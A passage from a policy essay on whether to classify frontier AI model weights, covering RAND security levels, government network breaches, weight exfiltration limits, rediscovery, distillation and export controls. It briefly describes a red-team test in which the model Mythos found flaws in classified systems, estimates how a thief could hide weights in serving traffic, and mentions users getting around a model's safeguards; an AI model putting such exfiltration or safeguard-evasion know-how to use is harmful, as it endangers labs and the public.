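Two layers let through 25 percent of attacks, four about 6 percent, and eight 0.4 percent. But if every layer runs on the same flawed operating system, one flaw could open all eight. RAND therefore asks for independent layers, though independence is expensive and hard to check.

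RAND says that SL5 "is currently not possible" and that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include, but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This disagreement makes it hard to say exactly how much protection an isolated network would give a frontier model.

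Since 2024, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has begun turning RAND's highest level into detailed requirements. The preliminary draft devotes a chapter to Directive 705, so a private lab could build to the intelligence agencies' standard without holding any government secrets. It still lists open questions about encryption, networks and personnel. The Defense Department has also begun writing into contracts its certification scheme for contractors' unclassified systems, which RAND expected to become part of SL3.

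RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that *confidential computing* was a good next step. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, which would help because ordinary encryption doesn't protect data in use. It wasn't ready for large AI models in 2024, but AI chips now offer it. In October 2025, though, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several versions with equipment costing less than $1,000, so a lab would still need guards and a locked room.

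Attackers have improved too. Sella Nevo, one of the lead researchers on RAND's 2024 study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help hackers with few resources. The study sorted attackers by money, staff and skill. A good AI model can partly replace all three, so a system that met SL3 in 2024 may not stop the same group of criminals today. Nevo now wants a national sprint to reach SL5.

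### Aschenbrenner's case for government security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that only the government can secure AI labs against states. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A finished model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets the benefit of years of work and enormous spending at once.
2. China will eventually realize how important advanced AI is and make stealing it a top priority, with billions of dollars and thousands of people.
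3. No private company can withstand that. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still be able to steal the weights, and that getting the odds below 10 percent would take something close to a government project.
4. The government has the powers and experience that companies lack. It can vet people intensively, threaten them with prison, guard data centers like military bases and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack.

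Only one of the powers in the last step is a criminal penalty. The rest concern people, buildings and expertise.

He also explains why labs won't do enough by themselves. Suppose strict security slows a lab's research by 10 percent. The lab may refuse it because its American rivals would overtake it, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay and China stole nothing. This is a good argument for making security compulsory, but it applies equally to any compulsory rule, whether or not the government classifies the weights.

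The third step is the weakest. Aschenbrenner doesn't name the expert, and RAND's conclusion is milder, since help from the national security community is a lot less than a government project. His own comparison with trading firms is also evidence against it. He says an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep their secrets. This suggests that private companies can protect valuable ideas fairly well, at least from competitors. It isn't much evidence that they can protect them from a determined foreign state, which may not care about trading strategies at all.

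Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record on security is imperfect. How imperfect it is matters a great deal to the fourth step.

### Three breaches of government secrets

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, which investigators called agent.btz, spread through both classified and unclassified networks at Central Command, which directs American forces in the region. The Pentagon took about 14 months to clean it up and temporarily banned flash drives. Many researchers and officials have attributed the attack to Russia.

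So malware can reach an isolated network if people carry files in and out, which they always end up doing. Getting secrets out is harder, because malware on a network with no internet connection can't send a file to Moscow until someone carries an infected drive to a connected computer. Officials have never publicly shown that agent.btz got any classified files out this way. A short document could leave on such a drive unnoticed, but several terabytes of weights almost certainly couldn't.

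In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, discovered that hackers had stolen background investigation files on about 21.5 million people, as well as 5.6 million fingerprints. American officials blamed China. The hackers had used a contractor's login, and the agency hadn't required a second proof of identity on many of its systems.

The clearance files described the debts, relatives, drug use and foreign friends of people trusted with government secrets, and they were stored on an unclassified network. If thousands of AI researchers applied for clearances, the government would collect the same information about them. A foreign service that stole it would learn which researchers were short of money or had parents it could threaten, so the clearance system would make recruitment easier unless it kept this information safe.

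In early 2018 Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a company working for a Navy research center in Rhode Island. The data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile, as well as submarine radio and code material. It was again stored on an unclassified network, although officials thought much of it was sensitive enough to count as classified when combined.

The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, stored mostly at one byte each, so its weights take up about as much space as the Navy files. State hackers have already copied about that much data from a defense contractor that worked under government security rules and faced criminal penalties for mishandling secrets.

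Supporters of classification can fairly reply that both of the big thefts came from unclassified systems. As far as the public knows, insiders like Snowden and Schulte were responsible for the bulk thefts from American classified networks. This suggests that isolation works against hackers, but the public record overstates how well. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

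The thefts of unclassified material also show that classification would not fully protect an AI lab. Officials can classify the weights and the best training methods, but engineers will still have calendars, purchase orders, emails to chip suppliers and drafts that nobody has marked yet. A hacker who reads enough of these may work out much of what the lab wanted to hide.

Classified networks also run ordinary software. In November 2026, an internal NSA network for sharing classified information went down temporarily because of an attempt to patch PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026). WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton,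 said it wasn't a cyberattack. Isolating a network hides flaws in such software from outsiders, but staff still have to fix them because malware can get in on a flash drive.

### Senator Warner and Claude Mythos

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His source was General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command. The claim sounded like proof that the government can't protect its secrets.

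Warner was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing. According to the committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the witnesses were a lawyer from a technology trade group and three people from research institutes. None of them could confirm what Rudd had told him. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing of new models, which gave him a reason to pick a dramatic example.

Intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified systems in a red-team exercise, in which an organization attacks itself to find weaknesses. No outsider had hacked the NSA. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reports that the test was part of Project Glasswing, a restricted program for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

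An unnamed US official later gave a narrower account, saying that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours, which doesn't mean that it could exploit them that fast. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the whole account comes from this one official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

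Shashank Joshi, who reported Warner's remark in The Economist, warned against taking it literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions" and said he should have added caveats.

In a letter to the government, more than 100 security experts and executives called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the model, which gave them a reason to play down its abilities. If they were right, attackers could find the same kinds of flaws with other models, including ones that anyone can download.

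The public accounts don't include where in the network Mythos started. If the testers installed it on a machine inside the classified network, the exercise skipped breaking in, which is the step isolation is supposed to make difficult. It would then show that an intruder already inside could move around quickly, but not that a hacker in Beijing could get in. The agencies may well have good reason to worry, but Warner's sentence is poor evidence that isolated networks don't work.

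Running the test might even leave agencies better off, because they could fix what it found. That benefit depended on good relations with the company. Later in June, Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA had lost access to Mythos in a wider dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

### A model that the public can use

The biggest problem with isolated networks is that AI companies make their money on the internet. Hundreds of millions of people send questions to models like ChatGPT. Each answer has to come from a machine that holds the model's weights or is connected to one that does, so the copy that serves the public can't be completely isolated.

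At RAND's SL5, the weights stay on an isolated network "except for production use", which accounts for most of a commercial model's use. RAND says more research is needed before a company can serve customers at that level. It suggests building devices that hold the weights, accept questions and give answers, and physically can't do anything else.

Until those exist, companies can limit how much data leaves the machines. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the connection lets out *r* bytes per second, copying all of them takes at least

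*t* = *W* / *r*

If the weights are 2 terabytes and the connection is limited to 100 kilobytes per second, a thief would need 231 days to copy them. The limit is a strong defense, and it works even if no one recognizes the thief. The same connection could carry answers to about 500 people at once, assuming each receives 50 tokens (short pieces of words) per second and a token is four bytes.

Suppose a million people use the model at once. Its answers would total 200 megabytes per second, enough to carry out all the weights in under three hours. A thief couldn't take over all that traffic unnoticed, but if he hid the weights in 1 percent of it, he would need less than 12 days. To prevent this, the company would have to divide the service among many machines, limit each one's output separately and watch for odd patterns. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work without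 ruining the service.

A limit like this doesn't protect algorithmic insights, because a 5-kilobyte description of a training method would get through the slower connection in a twentieth of a second.

A company could keep its best model on an isolated network and sell a weaker one to the public. Aschenbrenner wants to go further and put the machines that serve models under the same security as those that train them. That might be fine for a model that only researchers and government agencies use, but for a public product it would either fail to isolate anything or put the company out of business.

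Classifying the weights would also create a legal problem, because officials would have to decide whether the model's answers were classified too. They could decide that the answers are harmless, much as the government lets the public use GPS without revealing the secret codes that control the military signal. But nobody could rule out that a clever user might extract something important from the answers, and rivals can already use them to imitate a model through distillation.

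An export control order, a much milder restriction than requiring customers to have clearances, has already shut down a public service. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos and Fable, a more limited version of Mythos that the company had just released. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

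### The copy of o3 at Los Alamos

Some users work on isolated networks. In 2025 OpenAI carried a copy of the weights of o3, one of its reasoning models, to Los Alamos National Laboratory by hand. The laboratory runs the model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories share.

Isolation is easy in this case because the scientists have clearances, work in secure buildings, and are few enough for one machine to serve them all. A hacker trying to steal o3 from Venado would face most of the obstacles described in this section.

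A foreign state hacker wouldn't need to break into Los Alamos to steal o3, because OpenAI was selling access to the model online at the same time from its own data centers. Los Alamos protected its own copy very well, but its security didn't cover the others. RAND warns that extra, less secure copies can let a thief get around good security elsewhere.

The laboratory needed the isolated network because scientists would be asking o3 about nuclear weapons, and the questions and answers could be secret. Nobody had to classify the model itself. It was an ordinary commercial model that came under the government's strongest security rules because of where people used it.

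### Security rules without the secret status

Nearly all of the direct benefit of classification against hackers comes from its security rules, and a company can adopt most of them voluntarily. It can disconnect a training cluster from the internet, build a room to the Directive 705 standard and pay outsiders to try to break in.

An AI company that didn't classify its model weights would find it harder to get NSA-certified encryption devices, which are generally available only to the government and its contractors, and classified warnings about Chinese hackers, which NSA officials can't show to people without clearances. Getting either requires a relationship with the government, but the company doesn't have to classify its own weights. A company with a few cleared employees could receive a warning about an attack on an entirely unclassified model.

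Classification would mainly make security rules compulsory. Once the weights are validly classified, the chief executive can't legally move a copy to a normal server before a product launch because the isolated network is too slow. If he does, he risks prison. A disclosure penalty can therefore hinder foreign hackers even if it doesn't deter them, because they often get in through a shortcut taken by an insider, whom American police can arrest.

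Over about five years, Nghia Pho, who developed hacking tools at the NSA, took classified material home to work on it. According to news reports, Russian hackers stole it from his home computer with the help of Kaspersky antivirus software. Kaspersky denied helping Russian intelligence. In 2018, a judge sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison for keeping the material. Taking that work home probably wouldn't have been a crime under trade secret law alone.

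The threat of prison might make another engineer leave his work at the office, where the isolated network can protect it, but it didn't stop Pho, who had a clearance and years of training. A computer that blocked copying of the files would have stopped him.

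## Independent rediscovery and imitation

A computer that blocks copying can't stop a rival from working out the same method without seeing the file. If a lab in Hangzhou runs its own experiments and finds a training technique that an American company has kept secret, the lab hasn't taken anything or broken a promise.

Trade secret law allows this, so both companies may use the technique and neither can sue the other for it.

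Classification would add little protection against independent rediscovery. The Espionage Act can apply to a foreigner who obtains American defense information abroad, as it did to Alfred Zehe. But a researcher in Hangzhou who learned the method from her own experiments didn't obtain it from the United States, and classifying a document in California doesn't make her results secret. The American government could slow her down by restricting exports of the chips she needs, but export controls work the same way whether or not the method is classified.

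An American researcher without a clearance would probably be free to rediscover a classified method too. Suppose a startup in Boston independently discovers a training method that the government has classified at a frontier lab. Officials have no obvious power to classify the startup's own work, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that the founders knew the method was secret. A former employee of the frontier lab couldn't claim independent discovery if she already knew the method from her work there.

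The main exception is Restricted Data, which is secret no matter who works it out. Zhang and Henderson note that the Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone about to disclose it. They want the government to check whether AI systems doing their own research could reconstruct nuclear secrets. But the Restricted Data rules cover only nuclear information, and they can't stop foreign physicists from designing a bomb themselves. Soviet physicists would probably have done so even without spies.

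### How GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography

The clearest example of outsiders rediscovering a government secret comes from cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. An army therefore had to produce, deliver and guard enormous numbers of keys.

James Ellis (not the judge in *Rosen*) worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he writes that everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret.

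Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 report from the Bell Telephone company. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he had added it. The system was impractical, but it didn't need a shared key, because the receiver took part in the scrambling. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work this way, and within minutes he had proved that it could in theory. He wrote up the proof in January 1970.

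The proof uses three enormous tables of numbers, which an enemy may also have:

1. The receiver picks a secret number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*.
2. The sender uses *x* and the message *p* to find an entry in the second table, *z*, and sends it back.
3. The receiver uses *z* and *k* to find *p* in the third table.

If the first two tables are random enough, an eavesdropper who sees *x* and *z* can't recover the message. But nobody could build tables that big, so GCHQ needed a formula to replace them.

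Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that a colleague described the problem to him in mathematical terms and that he worked out the basic method at home that night. Some people at GCHQ thought Ellis's idea was crazy, but Cocks was too new to know how many of them had tried it and failed.

In his method, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and openly sends the product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number *M* and calculates

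*C* = *M*ᴺ mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone who knows *P* and *Q* can easily get *M* back from *C*. An eavesdropper would have to work out which primes make up *N*, which is extremely hard if they are large.

For example, let *P* be 3 and *Q* be 5, so *N* is 15. To send the number 7, the sender divides 7¹⁵ by 15 and sends the remainder, 13. The receiver, who knows the primes, finds that 13³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that leaves those remainders when divided by 5 and 3 is 7.

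In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, wrote up a different method, which he later simplified. In the simplified version, two people openly agree on a number *x* and a large number *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ mod *q*, and the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *x*ᵇ mod *q*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number. Both get *x*ᵃᵇ mod *q*, which they can use as a key because an eavesdropper can't easily calculate it.

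Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method almost identical to Williamson's. They didn't know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the RSA algorithm, and Ellis calls Cocks's method a special case of it.

| Idea | Written up at GCHQ | Appeared in the open | Gap |
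|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson wrote up his simpler method long after he thought of it.

GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, when it put the papers online. *Going to war over prime numbers*, by the journalist Campbell (1999), reports that historians were unhappy because the agency wouldn't show them the originals, so they couldn't check the dates. Diffie accepted that the claim was probably true. In a 2016 speech at MIT, *Front doors and strong locks*, the agency's director announced the release of facsimiles of two of Ellis's papers from 1970 (Hannigan, 2016). The facsimiles support the date of the original idea, but not the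 dates of Cocks and Williamson's work on it.

### What the secrecy bought

GCHQ seems to have kept public-key cryptography secret very well, and there is no evidence that it leaked before Diffie and Hellman published. Even so, the agency had the basic idea to itself for only about six years, and RSA for little more than three. Harsher penalties or stricter access lists wouldn't have given it any longer.

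GCHQ also made little use of those years. According to Chalkdust, it seriously considered using Cocks's method but decided that this would be too expensive, because the computers of the time would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow. Cocks thinks this was the right decision.

The cryptographer Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, is more critical, saying that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance, and that the British didn't see it as a way to manage keys. He must be wrong about keys, because Ellis started from the army's trouble with them. He has a better case about digital signatures, which let someone prove who sent a message, because the academics invented them and they turned out to be very useful.

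Secrecy probably made the idea harder to develop. In one of his papers, Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out that an academic could have asked the best mathematicians in the world.

The secret also didn't reach some of the people on GCHQ's own side who could have used it. A leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first learned about digital signatures from *Scientific American*, where Cocks also found out about RSA, and started work on them immediately. By 1986 there was RSA equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan.

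Ellis defended the secrecy by arguing that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. Campbell thinks history has proved him wrong. That goes a little too far, because GCHQ breaks codes as well as making them and may have benefited from a few years in which other governments didn't have the idea, though nobody has shown that it did. From 1977 on, the secrecy mostly hid the fact that GCHQ had the idea first.

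We can't infer from one famous case how often outsiders rediscover secrets, since we hear about the secrets they rediscovered and may never hear about the rest. The German physicists who measured graphite wrongly never found out what the Americans were hiding. But the GCHQ case is unusually good evidence that rediscovery is possible, because Diffie and Hellman had no British product to copy.

### How quickly rivals catch up in AI

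In AI, the best available evidence is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The usual method is to take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method in June and found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. The best closed model at the time scored considerably higher than both GLM-5.2 and the older closed model that GLM-5.2 had matched.

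The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) reported that open models had trailed the best closed models on this score by an average of four months since January, with a gap of 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

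That doesn't necessarily mean open models are falling further behind, because the scores are imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores about 152, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, scores 158.

The true lag could be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index understates it by as much, the true lag is nearly eight months. However, private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

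The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking ability. Its July 2026 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimated that these models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only those from nearly seven months earlier on the 32-step attack.

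AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will soon match the big jump that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later results suggest they hadn't matched it by the autumn. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the institute and its American counterpart, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed well below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

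In another well-known case, a rival reproduced a particular method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it hid the model's raw reasoning and didn't publish the details of its method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* notes that DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, only four months later. By comparison, it had taken more than a year for an open model to match GPT-4.

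DeepSeek had a much easier job than Diffie and Hellman because it knew that the method worked and roughly what sort of training it involved. It could therefore put its effort into an approach that was almost certain to succeed. OpenAI also claims that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on ChatGPT's answers.

### Copying a model from its answers

*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) explains how distillation works. The imitator sends the original model a huge number of carefully chosen questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It needs access to the model's answers, but not the weights, the code or a spy. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

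In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and automatically collected its models' answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By April the White House's science office was accusing China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

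The companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in keeping Chinese rivals away from their models, and outsiders can't easily check the figures. Americans also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk admitted in court this year that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's.

No court has published a decision on whether distillation is trade secret theft. An imitator can argue that distillation is only reverse engineering, which trade secret law allows. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build imitations. They could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot took more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court said that this could be improper even though anyone was free to look up a quote by hand. Tishler thinks that a court could easily say the same about distillation. Collecting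 damages from a company in China would be harder.

Classifying the weights would do nothing about distillation as long as the public could still use the model.

Imitation has limits. The imitator doesn't learn how the company trained the original model, and it has to wait for the next release to copy further improvements. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason K3 did so badly at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible, since an imitator will pick up common abilities more easily than rare ones. Alternatively, Moonshot may just have spent less effort teaching K3 to hack.

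### What the lag can't show

A four-month lag in Epoch's data doesn't show how the rival caught up. Its researchers might have rediscovered the method, read a hint in a paper, hired someone who knew it, distilled the model, or received stolen files from an intelligence service. Or they might have reached the same score by a different method.

The lag doesn't measure how long the secret lasted, either. It starts when a closed model goes on sale, but the company may have discovered the method many months earlier. The lag can also continue after the secret is lost, since a lab that stole a training method on the first day might still be a year behind if it didn't have enough chips to use it.

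These estimates can't show whether tighter secrecy would help. Better security could lengthen the lag a lot if rivals catch up mainly by stealing, but it would make little difference if they mostly rediscover methods.

### How long a secret lasts

A simple model shows how much depends on rediscovery. Suppose a secret can be lost in four independent ways, each with a constant yearly rate. A rate of 0.5 means one loss every two years on average. If the rates add up to λ, the chance that the secret survives for *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), and its average life is

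*T* = 1 / λ

As an invented example, suppose the yearly rates at which a secret is lost are 0.2 for disloyal insiders, 0.4 for carelessness, 0.5 for hacking and 1.5 for rediscovery. They add up to 2.6, so the secret lasts 4.6 months on average. If classification halved the rates for insiders and carelessness, the secret would last 5.2 months on average, about 18 days longer.

If rediscovery is rare, with a rate of 0.1, the secret initially lasts 10 months. The same improvement in security extends that to 13.3 months.

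| Security | Average life if rediscovery is likely (1.5 a year) | Average life if rediscovery is rare (0.1 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.6 months | 10 months |
| Insider and careless losses halved | 5.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Hacking losses halved too | 5.9 months | 18.5 months |
| Rediscovery is the only risk left | 8 months | 10 years |

Even perfect security couldn't make the first secret last more than eight months on average.

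A training technique that several labs are already looking for is probably like the first secret, especially once a product has shown that it works. Ellis's idea was more like the second in 1970, when hardly anyone outside government was interested in cryptography. The result of an experiment that only two or three companies can afford to run might also be like the second, as might a list of weaknesses in a particular company's defenses.

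Nobody will rediscover a model's weights, so good security could keep them secret for years. But a stolen model is worth much less once the thief can download an equally good one, which, judging by the lag estimates, often becomes possible in well under a year.

In reality, the four rates aren't constant or independent. Rediscovery gets much more likely after a company releases a product and as computing power gets cheaper. A rival can learn where to look from a careless remark, even if the remark doesn't give away the method. Tishler imagines an engineer who joins a competitor and tells it which questions draw out the best abilities of his old employer's AI. This insider leak would make distillation faster. The model also treats every loss as total, but if a friendly company rediscovers a method and keeps quiet, the secret is still safe from China.

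Classification could make rediscovery more likely by driving Chinese researchers out of American labs. Halving insider and careless losses lowers the total rate by 0.3, so an equal rise in the rediscovery rate would cancel the benefit. For the first secret, that is an increase of only a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.8, while for the second the rediscovery rate would have to quadruple.

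## Getting the same protection without classifying

Classification would drive many foreign researchers out of American labs, so the government should look for other ways to get the same benefits. It can restrict exports, write security conditions into contracts and help companies vet their staff. Congress can also create new crimes.

### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, willfully exporting controlled technology without a license carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, while an ordinary leak of classified information carries up to ten years in prison. For a first offender who evaded national security export controls, the Sentencing Guidelines start at 63 to 78 months, compared with 51 to 63 months for disclosing defense information that isn't Top Secret.

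Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in San Francisco counts as exporting it to the colleague's country. Officials determine that country by the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

The deemed-export rule doesn't count green card holders as foreign, although they can't get a full security clearance. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, has a green card, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so the rule wouldn't have restricted what OpenAI could tell him.

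Unlike trade secret law, export controls also bind the technology's owner. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, complains that American firms sell AI training data to Chinese labs, and argues that the government can stop these sales under existing law. A trade secret claim couldn't stop them, because the seller owns the data. The Commerce Department can also fine a company for an unlawful export without proving intent, so export controls cover some carelessness.

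But the controls apply only to technology that the government has singled out. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. That May, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule.

### The letter to Anthropic

An export control led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. In a letter dated June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality.

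Export controls can compel a company to act very quickly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply when the government first used them to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. By comparison, an agency has 30 days just to decide whether to classify something a contractor has produced.

These controls can also be lifted quickly. The department let a small group of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts 18 days when the models were unavailable worldwide and wants the government to have a milder option. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, has sued over the directive.

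The letter shows that the government can cut off a lab's foreign researchers without classifying anything. According to Homeland Security News Wire, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected. The letter is weak evidence about protecting secrets, though, because its apparent purpose was to keep foreigners from misusing a product. Mondaq links it to reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and create cybersecurity threats.

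Suppose the Commerce Department had put a model's weights and training method under permanent export controls. An engineer who kept a copy of the weights at home in Oakland wouldn't have exported anything. Nor would he if he explained the method to an American friend who was starting a rival company. If the weights and method were classified, he could go to prison for either act.

The case would be harder to predict if he posted the weights online. Sending them to a foreign server would be an export, but the regulations generally don't apply to technology that is available to the public without restriction. He could argue that his own upload had made the weights public. Prosecutors would answer that a leaker can't avoid the license requirement by making the leak public. The company would have a better argument if it chose to release the weights, so export controls might stop it from selling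 a model to a customer in Shanghai but still allow it to publish the weights for anyone to download.

### A new crime for leakers

An engineer who posts weights on principle may escape the federal trade secret law because he doesn't intend anyone to benefit economically. Congress could fix this without classifying anything by making it a crime to knowingly publish a trade secret without the owner's consent, whatever the motive. It could limit the new offense to the weights and training methods of frontier models.

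A similar crime already exists for government employees. Under Section 1905 of the federal criminal code, officials who disclose trade secrets they learn through their jobs face up to a year in prison and dismissal. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was supposed to profit.

Congress has also acted quickly before to close a gap in the trade secret law. In 2012 an appeals court explained why it had overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who took trading software from Goldman Sachs. The court held that the law didn't cover the software because the bank used it internally and never sold it. Congress changed the law later that year.

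California may not need a new law. Section 499c of its penal code covers someone who takes or uses a trade secret intending to deprive the owner of control over it, and it doesn't require an economic benefit. An engineer who writes in an essay that no company should control the weights has more or less admitted that intent. He would usually face up to three years in prison. If Daniel Nagin is right that the first few months of a sentence deter people much more than the last few years, this state law could provide a good part of the deterrence expected from classification, as long as California's prosecutors use it and engineers know about it.

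Amending the trade secret law would have one clear advantage over classification, which is that Congress could keep the protection for employees who show evidence of wrongdoing to a lawyer or a government official. Congress could also add a separate offense for losing model weights through gross negligence.

Even with an amendment, the owner could publish the secret or let someone else disclose it. The amendment wouldn't require a company to do anything to prevent leaks, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the information was a trade secret.

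The Justice Department could make the existing laws a stronger deterrent by enforcing them more often. National Law Review reports that the department's October 13 memorandum creating a task force on "super intelligence" cites the president's mandate that American leadership in AI be "safeguarded against compromise". The task force is supposed to write guidance on prosecuting AI crimes. It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, which would be useful in a case like Linwei Ding's, where prosecutors struggled to prove a link to a foreign government.

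### Vetting people without clearances

A company that does its own background checks usually learns only whether an applicant has a criminal record and held the jobs on her résumé. *AI Security Priorities* describes two ways for the government to help. The government could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or run selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance.

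President Trump has already endorsed this kind of help. On June 5, 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, he signed a memorandum on the use of AI by national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days to help secure the most advanced American AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting."

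*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) calls for the government to publish a clear framework for vetting foreign employees according to risk. It argues that this would let American labs keep hiring the world's best researchers while protecting national security. An engineer who can copy the weights of an unreleased model would presumably face much closer vetting than one who designs the company's billing page.

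They also point out that labs may need such a framework even if the government never controls a whole model. Before releasing a model, a lab tests whether it can help people build chemical or biological weapons, and some of the model's answers could be export-controlled information. If a foreign employee runs the test, the lab may have made an illegal export without anybody handing over a file.

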